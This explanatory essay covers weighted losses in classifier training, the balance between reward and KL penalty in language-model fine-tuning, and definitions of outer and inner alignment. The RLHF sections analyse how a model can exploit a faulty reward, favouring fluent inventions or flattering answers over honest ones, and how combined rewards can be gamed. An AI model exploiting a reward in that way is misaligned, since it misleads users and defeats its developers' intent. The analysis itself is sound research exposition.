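Suppose the true probabilities of the classes for some image are $q_y$, the class weights are $w_y$ and the model outputs $p_y$. The expected weighted loss on this image is

$$-\sum_y w_y\,q_y \log p_y$$

The outputs have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability between two classes leaves the loss unchanged. The slope $w_y q_y / p_y$ must therefore be the same for every class, which makes each output proportional to $w_y q_y$:

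$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_{k} w_k\,q_k}$$

With weights of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy, a true pneumonia probability of 10% gives weighted values of 9.9 for pneumonia and 0.9 for healthy, so the best output is 9.9/10.8, or 92%. A true probability of 1% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 99%. Applying the usual 50% threshold to the output is therefore the same as applying a 1% threshold to the true probability, so the weighted loss leads to the right decisions for this user.

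The paper's theorem also covers cases where the user gives partial credit, for instance when a wrong diagnosis leads to the same treatment as the right one. The best output for each answer is then proportional to the expected credit for giving that answer. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, a 30% chance of bronchitis and a 20% chance of being healthy, and the user gives half credit for confusing the two diseases. The expected credits are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20, so the best outputs are 46%, 39% and 14%.

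Someone who knows the credits can usually calculate the true probabilities from such outputs. But if the user gives full credit for either disease whenever the patient has one of them, both diseases always get the same output, and no one can calculate from the outputs which is more likely. The experiments used only simple class weights, for which this calculation is always possible.

### Why better evidence lowers the loss so little

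Suppose a group of patients has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the model finds a clue in the X-rays that divides them into two equal groups with chances of 20% and 80%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the clue reduces the expected loss per patient from 0.69 to 0.50. For the weighted loss, let the weights be 1.98 for patients with pneumonia and 0.02 for those without, which keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 and makes the average weight 1. The clue then reduces the expected loss only from 0.056 to 0.048. It hardly changes the best output, which goes from 99% for all the patients to 96% for one group and 99.7% for the other.

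For small amounts of evidence there is an exact formula. If a patient's probability of pneumonia is $q$, and $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights for pneumonia and healthy, a little more evidence lowers the weighted loss by

$$\frac{w_1 w_0}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

times as much as it lowers the unweighted loss.

| True probability of pneumonia | Best output | Value of evidence relative to the unweighted loss |
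|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

When using better evidence barely lowers the loss, gradient descent pushes the model only weakly towards using it. Autor and colleagues describe this as a weakened incentive to learn. In the extreme case where only errors on pneumonia cases have any weight, the best output is a 100% probability of pneumonia for every image, so the model can minimize the loss without using the images at all.

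Larger weights do not solve the problem. Multiplying both weights by 25 would restore the value of evidence for patients with a 50% risk, but it would also raise the value for patients with a 0.1% risk from 1.8 to 45, so the imbalance between the two groups would be just as large. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by 25 has the same effect as taking steps 25 times as long, and a developer would normally shorten the steps again to keep training stable. Adam, the optimiser used in the X-ray experiments, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels a common factor almost completely.

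### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images with computer-generated labels for 14 diseases. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. They trained a DenseNet-121 model, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 passes through the data. In separate experiments, they gave each of four diseases a weight 99 times that of every other class. In another experiment, they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

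For the photographs, they used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, also trained beforehand on a large image collection. They gave the extra weight to the hardest class in each dataset, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, because the model was already nearly perfect on the others.

They trained five models for each setting, with and without weights, and applied the formula for the best weighted output to the predictions of the unweighted models. To keep the losses comparable in size, they scaled the weights so that a model that outputs the base rates would start with the same expected loss in both cases. The table shows averages over the five runs. Utility is the average weight over all images, with incorrectly labeled images counted as zero, so higher is better.

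| Class with extra weight (share of training images) | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (0.3%) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart (1.2%) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (2.4%) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung (10.5%) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
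| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting models after training gave a lower average loss than training with weights in all seven settings. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 1.4% for infiltration. In every setting except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models had a lower loss than the best of the five models trained with weights. Five runs are not many, but this separation is unlikely to be due to chance.

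### Small differences in the decisions

A hospital cares about the labels, where the differences are much smaller. The loss for cats fell by 27%, the largest drop in the table, but utility rose by only 0.001. With the weights used for CIFAR-10, that corresponds to about one more correctly labelled cat among the 1,000 in the standard test set. The gain for maple trees corresponds to about two more correctly labelled trees out of 100. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, average utility did not change, and the best single cardiomegaly model came from weighted training.

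The pneumonia result is the most relevant in practice, since utility rose by almost 6%, but it depends on few patients. If pneumonia is as rare in the test images as in the training images, the test set contains only about 55 cases, each of which counts as much as 99 other images. Autor and colleagues also note how much the measure depends on single images of a rare class.

They also used the test data to pick the best point in each training run. This makes both procedures look better than they would on new patients, and it matters more for utility, which fluctuates from pass to pass. The researchers could have used the validation images for this choice, but they used them only to decide when to shorten the training steps. The selection cannot explain the difference in loss for pneumonia, because the adjusted models had lower loss after every pass in every run.

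Tuning is a more serious concern. Autor and colleagues kept the standard settings that other researchers had developed for training these networks with an unweighted loss. A different step size or more regularisation might have suited the weighted loss better. Xin and colleagues found that poorly tuned baselines explained many apparent improvements in multi-task learning, and poor tuning could also explain the weighted loss's weaker results here. Autor and colleagues also tested only two kinds of data and two types of network, both pretrained on other images.

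The premise is false only when the alternative to weighting includes the adjustment. Without it, the unweighted pneumonia models did clearly worse than the weighted ones on both loss and utility. A developer who cannot correct the outputs or move the threshold is therefore better off with the weights. This may seem to contradict the experiments by Cortes and colleagues, in which inverse-frequency weights usually did worse than plain cross-entropy even without any adjustment. The length of training may explain the difference, since the best X-ray results came within the first ten passes through the data, before the effect of the weights had much time to fade.

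### Does a weaker incentive explain the result?

Weighted training could have found the adjusted model, because adding the logarithm of each class weight to the offsets in the last layer turns an unweighted model into its adjusted version without changing the architecture. With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, weighted training would therefore do at least as well as the adjusted model on the weighted loss. The difference must come from the path that gradient descent takes or from the limited number of training images.

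Autor and colleagues favour the explanation that the flattened loss gives gradient descent too little slope to follow. A simpler possible explanation is that the training set contains only about 190 X-rays with pneumonia. With weights of 99 to 1, these X-rays make up almost a quarter of the total weight, so the peculiarities of a few images can strongly influence the model. Statisticians have long known that unequal weights make estimates less precise when all observations are equally reliable.

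The paper rejects this statistical explanation because, if it were true, unweighted models should do better even without adjustment, and they did not. This argument is unconvincing because unadjusted probabilities score badly on the weighted loss even when they are perfectly accurate. With weights of 99 and 1, a model that correctly gives the hospital's suspicious patients a 20% chance has an expected loss of 32 per patient, compared with 3.4 after adjustment. The unadjusted models' poor results therefore don't show how precisely they had learned the probabilities.

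The differences between diseases also do not clearly favour the incentive explanation. Under that explanation, weighted training should do the most harm for infiltration, which is common enough to put many patients in the range where the weighted loss barely rewards the use of evidence. Most patients have a very low probability of pneumonia, and in that range the weighted loss rewards the use of evidence more than the unweighted loss does. Yet among the X-ray results, infiltration showed the smallest difference and pneumonia the largest. Infiltration is a weak test, however, because a measure that hardly responds to evidence will also hardly respond to a loss of evidence.

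A low value for some evidence can even be exactly what the user needs. Suppose a very simple model can use only one of two clues:

- Clue A concerns 100 patients with a 50% risk of pneumonia and divides them into equal groups with risks of 20% and 80%.
- Clue B concerns 900 patients with a 1% risk and divides them into equal groups with risks of 0% and 2%.

Clue A lowers the total ordinary cross-entropy loss by 19, while clue B lowers it by only 6, so unweighted training favours clue A. With weights of 99 and 1, clue B lowers the loss by 389 and clue A by 41. At a risk of exactly 1%, raising an alarm and not raising one have the same expected harm, so suppose the user raises an alarm at 1% or more. Clue A changes no decision, since all 100 patients get an alarm either way, but clue B spares 450 healthy patients a false alarm. Here the model learns the useful clue only with weighted training,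 and no adjustment to the unweighted model can make up for a clue it never learned. A large network can learn both clues, which removes this trade-off or at least makes it less sharp.

There is therefore a stronger case for adjusting after training than for any one explanation of why it works. An experiment that varied the number of pneumonia images while keeping the weights fixed could help distinguish the two explanations. If the difference vanished with more data, imprecise estimates would be the more likely cause.

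### What earlier studies found

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave similar advice long before deep networks became common. If correct decisions cost nothing, a user should raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

For costs of 1 and 99, $p^*$ is again 1%. Elkan also proved that a learning method that always uses a threshold of 50% makes the same decisions if one multiplies the number or weight of healthy examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, here 1/99. In theory, then, changing the data has the same effect as changing the threshold.

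Elkan argued that in practice rebalancing the data hardly affects what two standard methods learn. A Bayesian classifier builds a separate description of each class, so changing the number of examples in a class changes only its estimated base rate. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and those questions stay much the same whatever the balance of classes. But pruning the tree afterwards, which removes branches that seem unnecessary, is very sensitive to the balance and can reduce the tree to a single answer when one class is rare. Elkan advised growing the tree on the original data, leaving it unpruned and applying the costs to its probabilities. Elkan's argument implies that rebalancing is mostly pointless, and Autor and colleagues go further, claiming that it can do harm.

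Applying the costs afterwards also makes it easy to give each case its own threshold. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above 3.8%. The bank can use the same model for both amounts, and if its costs change, it only has to recalculate the thresholds.

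Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*. They trained three types of model using nine public datasets on fraud, marketing, customer loss and credit, in which the cost of a mistake differed from case to case. For each type, they compared three losses: ordinary cross-entropy, cross-entropy weighted by cost, and the expected cost itself. The table shows the average savings, which is the share of the cost avoided compared with the cheaper of always answering "yes" and always answering "no". For the last column, they calibrated the predicted probabilities before applying the threshold.

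| Model and training loss | 50% threshold | Threshold from each case's costs | Same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, cost-weighted | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, cost-weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
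| Neural network, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Boosted trees, ordinary | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Boosted trees, cost-weighted | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Boosted trees, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The threshold mattered far more than the loss. Changing only the threshold raised savings from 0.12 to 0.41 for the neural network trained on ordinary cross-entropy. Weighted training with a 50% threshold achieved 0.40. Combining weighted training with the changed threshold reduced savings to 0.13, because this counted the costs twice. That mistake is easy to make when one team trains a model and another sets the threshold.

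The two best results in the table, both 0.41, came from ordinary training followed by a threshold based on costs. Their lead over weighted training is too small to show that weighting harmed the neural network. Autor and colleagues also report only small effects in earlier work that separated pneumonia from everything else, and they suggest that the harm grows with the number of classes. That is plausible, but they have not tested it by varying the number of classes within one experiment.

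Only logistic regression saved more when the costs were part of training, and only slightly. This fits the example of the two clues. A linear model often cannot get every probability right, so it helps to weight training toward the cases where accuracy matters most. Vanderschueren and colleagues likewise cite theoretical work in which training on costs can be better if the model cannot represent the true probabilities. Training on expected cost also kept the savings from boosted trees between 0.34 and 0.39 under all nine thresholds they tried, which could suit a developer who does not control which threshold the user applies.

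### Evidence from 2026

There appears to be no published replication of the X-ray or CIFAR experiments yet. The closest independent evidence is in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, which gave each example its own cost according to how clear-cut it was. For example, a mistake on an online comment that ten people agree is toxic has a higher cost than a mistake on one that splits them six to four. Kang and Mussmann used online comments, photographs of turkeys and of plants, and health records. They tried weighting the loss by cost, repeating costly examples, training only on the costliest ones and predicting the cost directly, but the benefits were inconsistent or absent.

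Unlike costs based on class, these costs depend on how ambiguous an example is. The models made most of their mistakes on ambiguous examples. On the comments, one model had an error rate of 5.3%, but its mistakes accounted for only 1.8% of the total cost. The extra weight on clear-cut examples therefore went largely to cases the model already got right. The study supports the general finding that putting costs into training often achieves little, but it does not show that doing so weakens learning.

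Research on planning problems is more favourable to training on costs. A delivery company, for instance, may predict travel times and then compute the cheapest set of routes. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that train the predictor on the cost of the final plan as effective, although many of them must repeatedly solve the planning problem during training. If a route's cost is the sum of its travel times, accurate average times would lead to the best routes without this training. The advantage of training on costs must then arise when the predictor cannot be accurate everywhere, as with the logistic regression models. An error on a road that no sensible route uses does no harm, and a loss based on the final plan need not penalise it.

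## Competing terms in the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people want. In this stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a simple rule, such as one that checks whether a maths answer is correct, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Both are proxies for what people want, so developers usually add a loss term that keeps the model from changing too much.

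### Reward against divergence

For a prompt $x$, training usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ gives the trained model's probability for each possible answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same for a reference model, normally a copy saved before this stage began. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. Reversing the signs turns the objective into a written loss with two terms, in which adding one unit of divergence raises the loss as much as losing $\beta$ units of reward.

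The divergence penalty is a form of regularisation. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, while this penalty pulls the model's probabilities towards those of a model that already writes sensible text. Lu and Jiang derive the best solution for a single training step, and the same derivation works for the whole objective:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

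Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B after training | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

If A is an evasive stock reply and B is correct, a $\beta$ of 10 loses almost all of the improvement, and the model still gives the evasive reply 89% of the time. If B is instead a fluent invention that the reward model mistakes for a correct answer, and A is the honest answer, a $\beta$ of 0.1 nearly eliminates the honest answer. The table is the same in both cases because the calculation uses only the reward and the reference probabilities.

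### When the penalty can prevent exploitation of a faulty reward

The penalty can take into account how common an answer was in the reference model. Suppose B is a strange string of words that the reference model produces once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so its probability is only 0.015%. The same $\beta$ raised another answer's probability from 10% to 94%. The penalty therefore works well when the answers that exploit the reward are very rare in the reference model and the real improvements are not.

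The KL penalty works badly against reward errors that favour an ordinary kind of answer, such as a long or flattering one, because the reference model already gives such answers often. It also fails if the error is large enough. With a reward of 5 instead of 1, the strange string's odds rise by a factor of $e^{25}$, and the model gives it almost every time. Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the second failure, provided that $\beta$ is not too small for the range.

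The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. Lu and Jiang's analysis measures the divergence from the model as it was at the start of each step, so every step shifts the odds again. Such a penalty slows the model in exploiting an error but does not limit how far it can eventually go. With $\beta = 10$, one step raises the probability of answer B from 10% to only 10.9%, but 50 steps raise it to 94%.

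Even a fixed reference model does little to protect rare good answers. The divergence is an average over the answers the new model gives, so it leaves out any answer the model has stopped giving. If the new model drops an answer that the reference model gave 1% of the time and shares its probability proportionally among the others, the divergence is only 0.01, compared with 13.8 for making a one-in-a-million answer certain.

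These calculations assume that training reaches the best solution, which real runs may not do. They also show how weak a penalty can be in practice. In the first version of their study, Lu and Jiang set $\beta$ to 0.001 for most training methods and to zero for two. At 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds between two answers by about 22,000. They compared ways of combining rewards, so their results don't show how much a stronger penalty would have helped.

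### Training for accuracy, brevity and clarity

Lu and Jiang trained models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three rewards. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer. Clarity is 1 if the response marks its final answer and shows some step-by-step structure. Two words such as "first" and "then" are enough to count as structure. Brevity is 1 if the response is shorter than the average response so far in training. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which started with an accuracy of 2% and an average length of 989 tokens.

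| Rewards used in training | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.6% | 53.5% | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 41.6% | 13.4% | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 46.5% | 35.9% | 99.2% | 113 |

When trained with all three rewards, the model first learned to solve nearly half the problems, then solved fewer while its responses got shorter. A developer watching only the combined reward might have missed this decline, because the clarity reward ended near its maximum and nearly all responses earned the brevity reward.

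The brevity reward is partly responsible. Someone who asks for brief solutions probably has a reasonable length in mind, but the reward sets no target length. It depends on the average length, which falls as the responses get shorter, so a response that was short enough early in training may be too long later. When trained on brevity alone, the model ended up writing responses of two tokens. Lu and Jiang used the same definition of brevity on all six of their main datasets. A fixed limit, such as 300 tokens, might have done less damage.

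Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the objectives' gradients, the usual test for conflict, in the three smaller models and found mostly no conflict. Their own test checks whether answers with high combined scores also do well on a given objective. Its predictions often matched what happened, but not always. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42% on a set of programming tasks, and coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 on news summaries, although the test had on average predicted improvement in both cases. The prediction is exact only for very small steps, and the declines appeared on test examples.

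### Which objective gives way

The first version of the study, from February 2026, compared seven existing ways of combining the rewards, and a later version compared nine. Different methods sacrificed different objectives. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GradNorm, which evens out the gradient sizes, quickly reduced accuracy in favor of brevity and clarity. A Lagrangian method, which raises the weight of any secondary objective below a set minimum, kept accuracy high but did worse on brevity and clarity. On a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy, while PAMA, an adaptation of MGDA, preserved it by hardly changing the model.

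The differences are clearest on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a required format. The three rewards there were the share of instructions followed, brevity, and "helpfulness", which was measured by counting words up to 150 and so conflicted with brevity.

| Method | How it combines the rewards | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
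| Dynamic | Weights that change during training | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | Minimum levels for secondary objectives | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | Only the objective furthest below its best value | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Adapts MGDA to language models | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Steps that improve every objective, if possible | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Similar gradient sizes | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
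| Nash-MTL | A bargain between objectives | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Similar rates of improvement | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Tchebycheff training ended with one-token responses and PAMA with responses of the maximum length. MGDA and FAMO scored almost perfectly on two rewards that seem incompatible, but the resulting models followed only about half of their instructions. The high scores were possible because the brevity reward's length limit depends on each run's own earlier responses, so a 150-word response can still be shorter than average. The plain weighted sum did as well as most of the more elaborate methods, much as it did in the multi-task experiments.

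The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. In runs with GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, accuracy suffered under all ten methods (Lu and Jiang's and the nine others) on one Qwen2.5 model, but under only one of the ten on a newer Qwen3 model of similar size. Size does not prevent the problem either. With changing weights, accuracy fell from 74% to 51% on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, while a Qwen3 model of the same size improved from 31% to 80% as its responses became shorter. Lu and Jiang's theory links the difference partly to how much probability a model already gives to the best answer, but calculating some of the theory's quantities for modern models would take too much computation.

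### What CTWA changed

Lu and Jiang's method, CTWA, applies their test after each update, measuring how strongly each reward varies with the signal that training uses to reinforce answers. If the running average for an objective drops below a target, CTWA raises that objective's weight. The first version of the paper set a target of 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two objectives, and reported that the method effectively mitigated the problem.

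The results are less favourable in the later version, where the method is called COVER. With the accuracy target at 0.15, accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell by 16.5 points from its peak, compared with 14.9 points under equal weights. A target of 0.40 reduced the fall to 10.1 points. Training never reached this target, so the weight on accuracy kept rising, from a third of the total to 74%, and the average response grew from 116 tokens to 189. Most of this looks like the effect of changing the relative weights, and a developer could also have set a higher weight on accuracy from the start.

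Some evidence suggests that the timing of the weight changes helps. On IFEval, COVER followed 71% of instructions, while fixed weights equal to its averages over training followed 68%. But equal weights achieved 69%, and results varied by two to four points between runs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 roughly halved the fall in accuracy, from 36 points to 19, while a target of 0.40 made it worse. COVER slowed the decline on the programming tasks with some loss of brevity. On the news summaries, it did not help coverage, which collapsed before the weights had risen far enough.

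### Preference data that contradicts itself

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

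where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, as in logistic regression. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The number $\beta$ again controls how far the trained model moves away from the reference.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when each objective has its own preference labels. The data were 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had chosen the better summary in each pair, and for the brevity objective, the shorter one was always labeled as better. In 60% of the pairs, people had chosen the longer summary, so the labels for the two objectives conflicted in those pairs.

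On such a pair, a weighted sum has a simple solution. Let $w$ be the weight on quality and $z$ the number inside $\sigma$ when the better summary counts as preferred. The combined loss is

$$-w\log\sigma(z) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-z)$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(z) = w$. With equal weights, $z$ is zero, so the model should keep the reference model's odds between the two summaries. With $w = 0.8$, it should multiply the odds of the better summary by $4^{1/\beta}$, which is 4 for $\beta = 1$ but about a million for $\beta = 0.1$. The size of the compromise thus depends on the divergence setting as well as on the weights.

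Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, calculates the gradient of each loss and their weighted sum, then adds a correction that favours the objective making the least progress. In CAGrad, the technique RACO builds on, the correction can favour that objective so strongly that it works against the user's priorities. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the correction might combine 0.3 of the first gradient with 0.7 of the second. RACO caps each gradient's share at the user's weight, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2, and then rescales the correction to a set length. In tests, the cap helped most when the weights were very unequal.

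On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, RACO improved both objectives, while a plain weighted sum and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model, generally improved the objective with the larger weight while worsening the other. RACO also had the best trade-off curve of the three methods on both this model and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

RACO's improvement on both objectives must have come from pairs where the objectives did not fully conflict. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the model favours the winner of each held-out pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. When quality and brevity favour different responses, their scores add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

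RACO also keeps the exchange rate between objectives. Chen and colleagues prove that any point it converges to is one where the weighted loss has zero gradient. A large network may have many such points, and RACO may find a better one or make better progress before training stops, but the user's weights still determine where it can converge.

The safety results are more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses to BeaverTails prompts with those of the other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79% and were above 50% in 18 of 24 comparisons. The six results below 50% all occurred when the user had given harmlessness at least half the weight. At those weights, RACO tended to gain a lot of helpfulness and lose a little harmlessness, which may not be what a user who put 80% of the weight on harmlessness wants. The percentages appear to be fractions of 83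 prompts. If so, results such as 51% or 49% are practically ties.

### How the training method sets the trade-off

Developers also influence the compromise between qualities when they choose a training method, even if they never set a weight for each one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B on example answers, then applied four methods to the same mixture of general and safety data. PPO uses a reward model and a divergence penalty. DPO builds the comparison with the reference model into its loss, and KTO adapts DPO to single answers labelled good or bad. ORPO has no reference model but adds a term for imitating the example answers.

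The researchers measured factuality, safety, brevity, diversity and "proactivity", which means offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request. All the methods had similar factuality on familiar kinds of prompts, but DPO and KTO did best on unfamiliar ones. PPO and DPO were the safest, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply on new data. PPO best balanced brevity and proactivity. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Janiak and colleagues add that, by one of three measures, these methods generally made a model's answers less diverse than training on examples alone. This would fit a penalty that grows little when rare answers disappear, though the methods differed little on the combined diversity score.

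Another language model judged most of these qualities. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 98% of the time on safety but only 63% of the time on brevity, so the claim about PPO's balance is less certain than the safety ranking. The safety score combines harmful answers with needless refusals, so two models with the same score can fail in opposite ways. The four methods also differ in too many ways to attribute the results to how they treat divergence. The study does show that models trained on human preferences can make different trade-offs, even when the data and the starting model are the same.

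### What carries over from classifiers

Byrd and Lipton found that class weights lose their effect once a network fits every training example. When two objectives give a pair contradictory labels, no network can fit both, however large it is, so the best solution for that pair depends on the weights for as long as training runs. If the objectives agree on a pair, the network can fit both labels, and the effect of the weights may well fade, as it did when Byrd and Lipton trained networks to classify cats and dogs.

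There is less evidence on whether regularisation harms particular groups. With the divergence penalty, as with weight decay, losing something rare barely changes the total, and Pinto and colleagues found that weight decay mainly raised the loss on rare tokens. But the scores for language models in this section are averages over many prompts, so they cannot show whether a different $\beta$ would help most kinds of question and harm a few, as stronger cropping did with classes of photographs. Finding out would require training with several values of $\beta$ and comparing the results for each kind of question.

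It is also unclear whether adjusting a language model after training works better than putting the weights on the objectives into training. A classifier's probabilities are easy to correct because there are few classes, but a language model has too many possible answers to list. One substitute is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. A developer can then change the weights without retraining, but generating the extra answers takes more computation. Janiak and colleagues included a version with 16 answers that used the same reward model as PPO. But they scored both methods on the five qualities, whereas a test like that of Autor and colleagues would have to score both by the same weighted reward.

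## Whether these failures are failures of outer alignment

A hospital whose classifier misses pneumonia may need a different loss, a longer training run, more X-rays or a lower decision threshold. AI safety researchers sort such failures by their source, and they call a fault in the training objective itself a failure of outer alignment. The definition of outer alignment has changed since 2019, and researchers disagree about whether the term is useful.

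### How the definition changed

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "outer alignment" while studying trained models that carry out searches. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter values, and a network that plans several moves ahead may be one too. If training produces such a network, training selects the network using one objective and the network selects its plans using another. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between these two objectives, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended.

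One example of an inner failure is an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may learn to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would head for some other red object, even though the programmers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

By this definition, the classifiers discussed so far can hardly have an inner alignment problem. Hubinger and colleagues note that training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers don't in general optimise anything themselves. They compare such systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer optimised its shape, not because it does any optimising itself.

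Outer alignment applies to any training objective, but the 2019 definition doesn't specify when a loss counts as matching a goal. Requiring an exact copy of the goal would rule out almost every loss. Hubinger later proposed a more workable standard, which Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes and examines. A loss is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally under it is aligned with our goals. If two models tie for the lowest possible loss and only one is aligned, the loss fails this standard because it doesn't favour the aligned model. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a more informal version of the test, which is whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the loss.

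The standard still needs a definition of an aligned model. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, just as a conscientious assistant can bring back the wrong medicine. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) combined this definition with the standard, calling an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are aligned in Christiano's sense.

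An X-ray classifier isn't trying to do anything, so we have to judge a classifier's alignment by whether the user would be satisfied with what it does. This standard is harder to meet than Christiano's, because a model that tries to do what the user wants but fails does not meet it.

### A test for sorting failures

The strict definition can serve as a test. The loss is at fault if even a model with the lowest possible written loss, averaged over unlimited data of the kind it will meet in use, would disappoint the user. If that model would satisfy the user, but the trained model's loss is needlessly high even on its training examples, the fault lies in optimisation or learning. If the trained model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, the fault lies in generalisation.

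The assumption of unlimited data excludes memorisation. On a fixed set of images, a model that has memorised all the answers has the lowest possible loss, whatever it does with other images. If such a model counted as optimal, no loss would count as outer aligned.

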